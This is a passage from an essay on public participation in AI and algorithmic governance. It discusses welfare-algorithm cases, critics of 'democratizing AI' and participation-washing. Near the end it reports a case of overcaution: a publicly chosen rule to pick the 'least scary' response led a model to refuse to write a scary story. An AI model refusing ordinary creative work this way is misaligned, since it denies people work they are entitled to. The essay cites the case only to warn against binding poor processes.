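A council of up to 15 people is too small to produce a meaningful percentage, but that may be an advantage, because in both Amsterdam and England the reasons people gave were a better guide to the later trouble than the number who agreed. Officials should take specific objections seriously even when an exercise does badly on the five questions, but should use its percentages as a forecast only when it does well on the first four. Answering the fifth question shows whether the forecast was right, which can help improve the next one.

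The authority of public input depends mainly on whether the organisers asked the affected people and gave them enough information to decide, and on what the organisers promised to do with the answer. It depends much less on whether the answer predicted what people did. If benefit claimants reject an algorithm in a fair and well-informed vote, the vote keeps its authority even if most of them would have complied anyway.

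### Critics of public participation

Some critics doubt that the public should have this kind of say. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, objects to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand for participation is poorly justified, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy, and that participation would duplicate existing institutions. In his view, it also takes resources, which leads to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand. He would rather democratize the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions.

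Several of the welfare cases support his view. Government lawyers had warned that Robodebt's averaging might be unlawful, and a tribunal had repeatedly rejected it, so officials who respected existing institutions would have stopped it without a citizens' panel. Amsterdam's council overlapped with other safeguards. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The time required matters too, since people with little education or money are often the hardest to recruit. Belgium's panel fell short of its target for people without an upper secondary qualification even though it paid its members.

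But existing institutions have gaps. Dutch parents who appealed against ruinous childcare debts lost for years because the highest administrative court upheld the rule that harmed them. A Brazilian who uses an American chatbot has no vote over the company or its regulator. Ovadya and colleagues also argue that AI companies can act faster than governments and know more about their systems, so leaving everything to regulators would make democratic control depend on the slower institution.

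Ovadya and colleagues agree that in most cases each person should simply choose which AI to use. But they think collective decisions may be necessary where one person's choice affects others, or where people's conduct, like the smoker's, differs from what they would want on reflection. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

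Publishing a system's rules is a less demanding way to provide accountability, which fits Himmelreich's approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values more easily when they are written in a constitution than when they come from the opaque choices of paid raters. People can then object to a rule without having taken part in writing it.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) worry about a different problem, which they call "participation-washing". They point out that international development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their projects. When cities require workshops before approving a building project, these can become a performance in which experts ignore what people ask for.

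Ofqual's chair came close to this when he cited the 89% in his letter to MPs. The figure had already failed to predict what people would accept. It also covered only the aims, and the respondents had never authorised the method that produced the grades.

Sloane and colleagues still want organisers to consult people, but through lasting partnerships and in consultations designed for a particular setting, with a real role for marginalised groups. They also want organisations to recognise that people already do unpaid work for AI systems, such as labelling pictures in website security checks, and to ask for consent and offer compensation. Amsterdam's standing council, which the city has since discontinued, fitted this advice better than a one-off survey does. The advice is harder for a chatbot company to follow, because it would learn little about users in a hundred other countries from a lasting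 relationship with one community.

Outsiders can use the levels that Ovadya and colleagues describe to detect participation-washing by comparing the power an organisation claims to have shared with the power it gave up. Meta, for example, gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts but only an advisory role on wider policy.

However, Ovadya and colleagues warn that making a poor process binding can commit an organisation to a bad decision. If the vote on Claude's rules had been binding, Anthropic would have had to keep the instruction to choose the "least scary" response, which led a model to refuse to write a scary story. At level 2, the company could have vetoed the rule, but only by a procedure or criteria it had set in advance.
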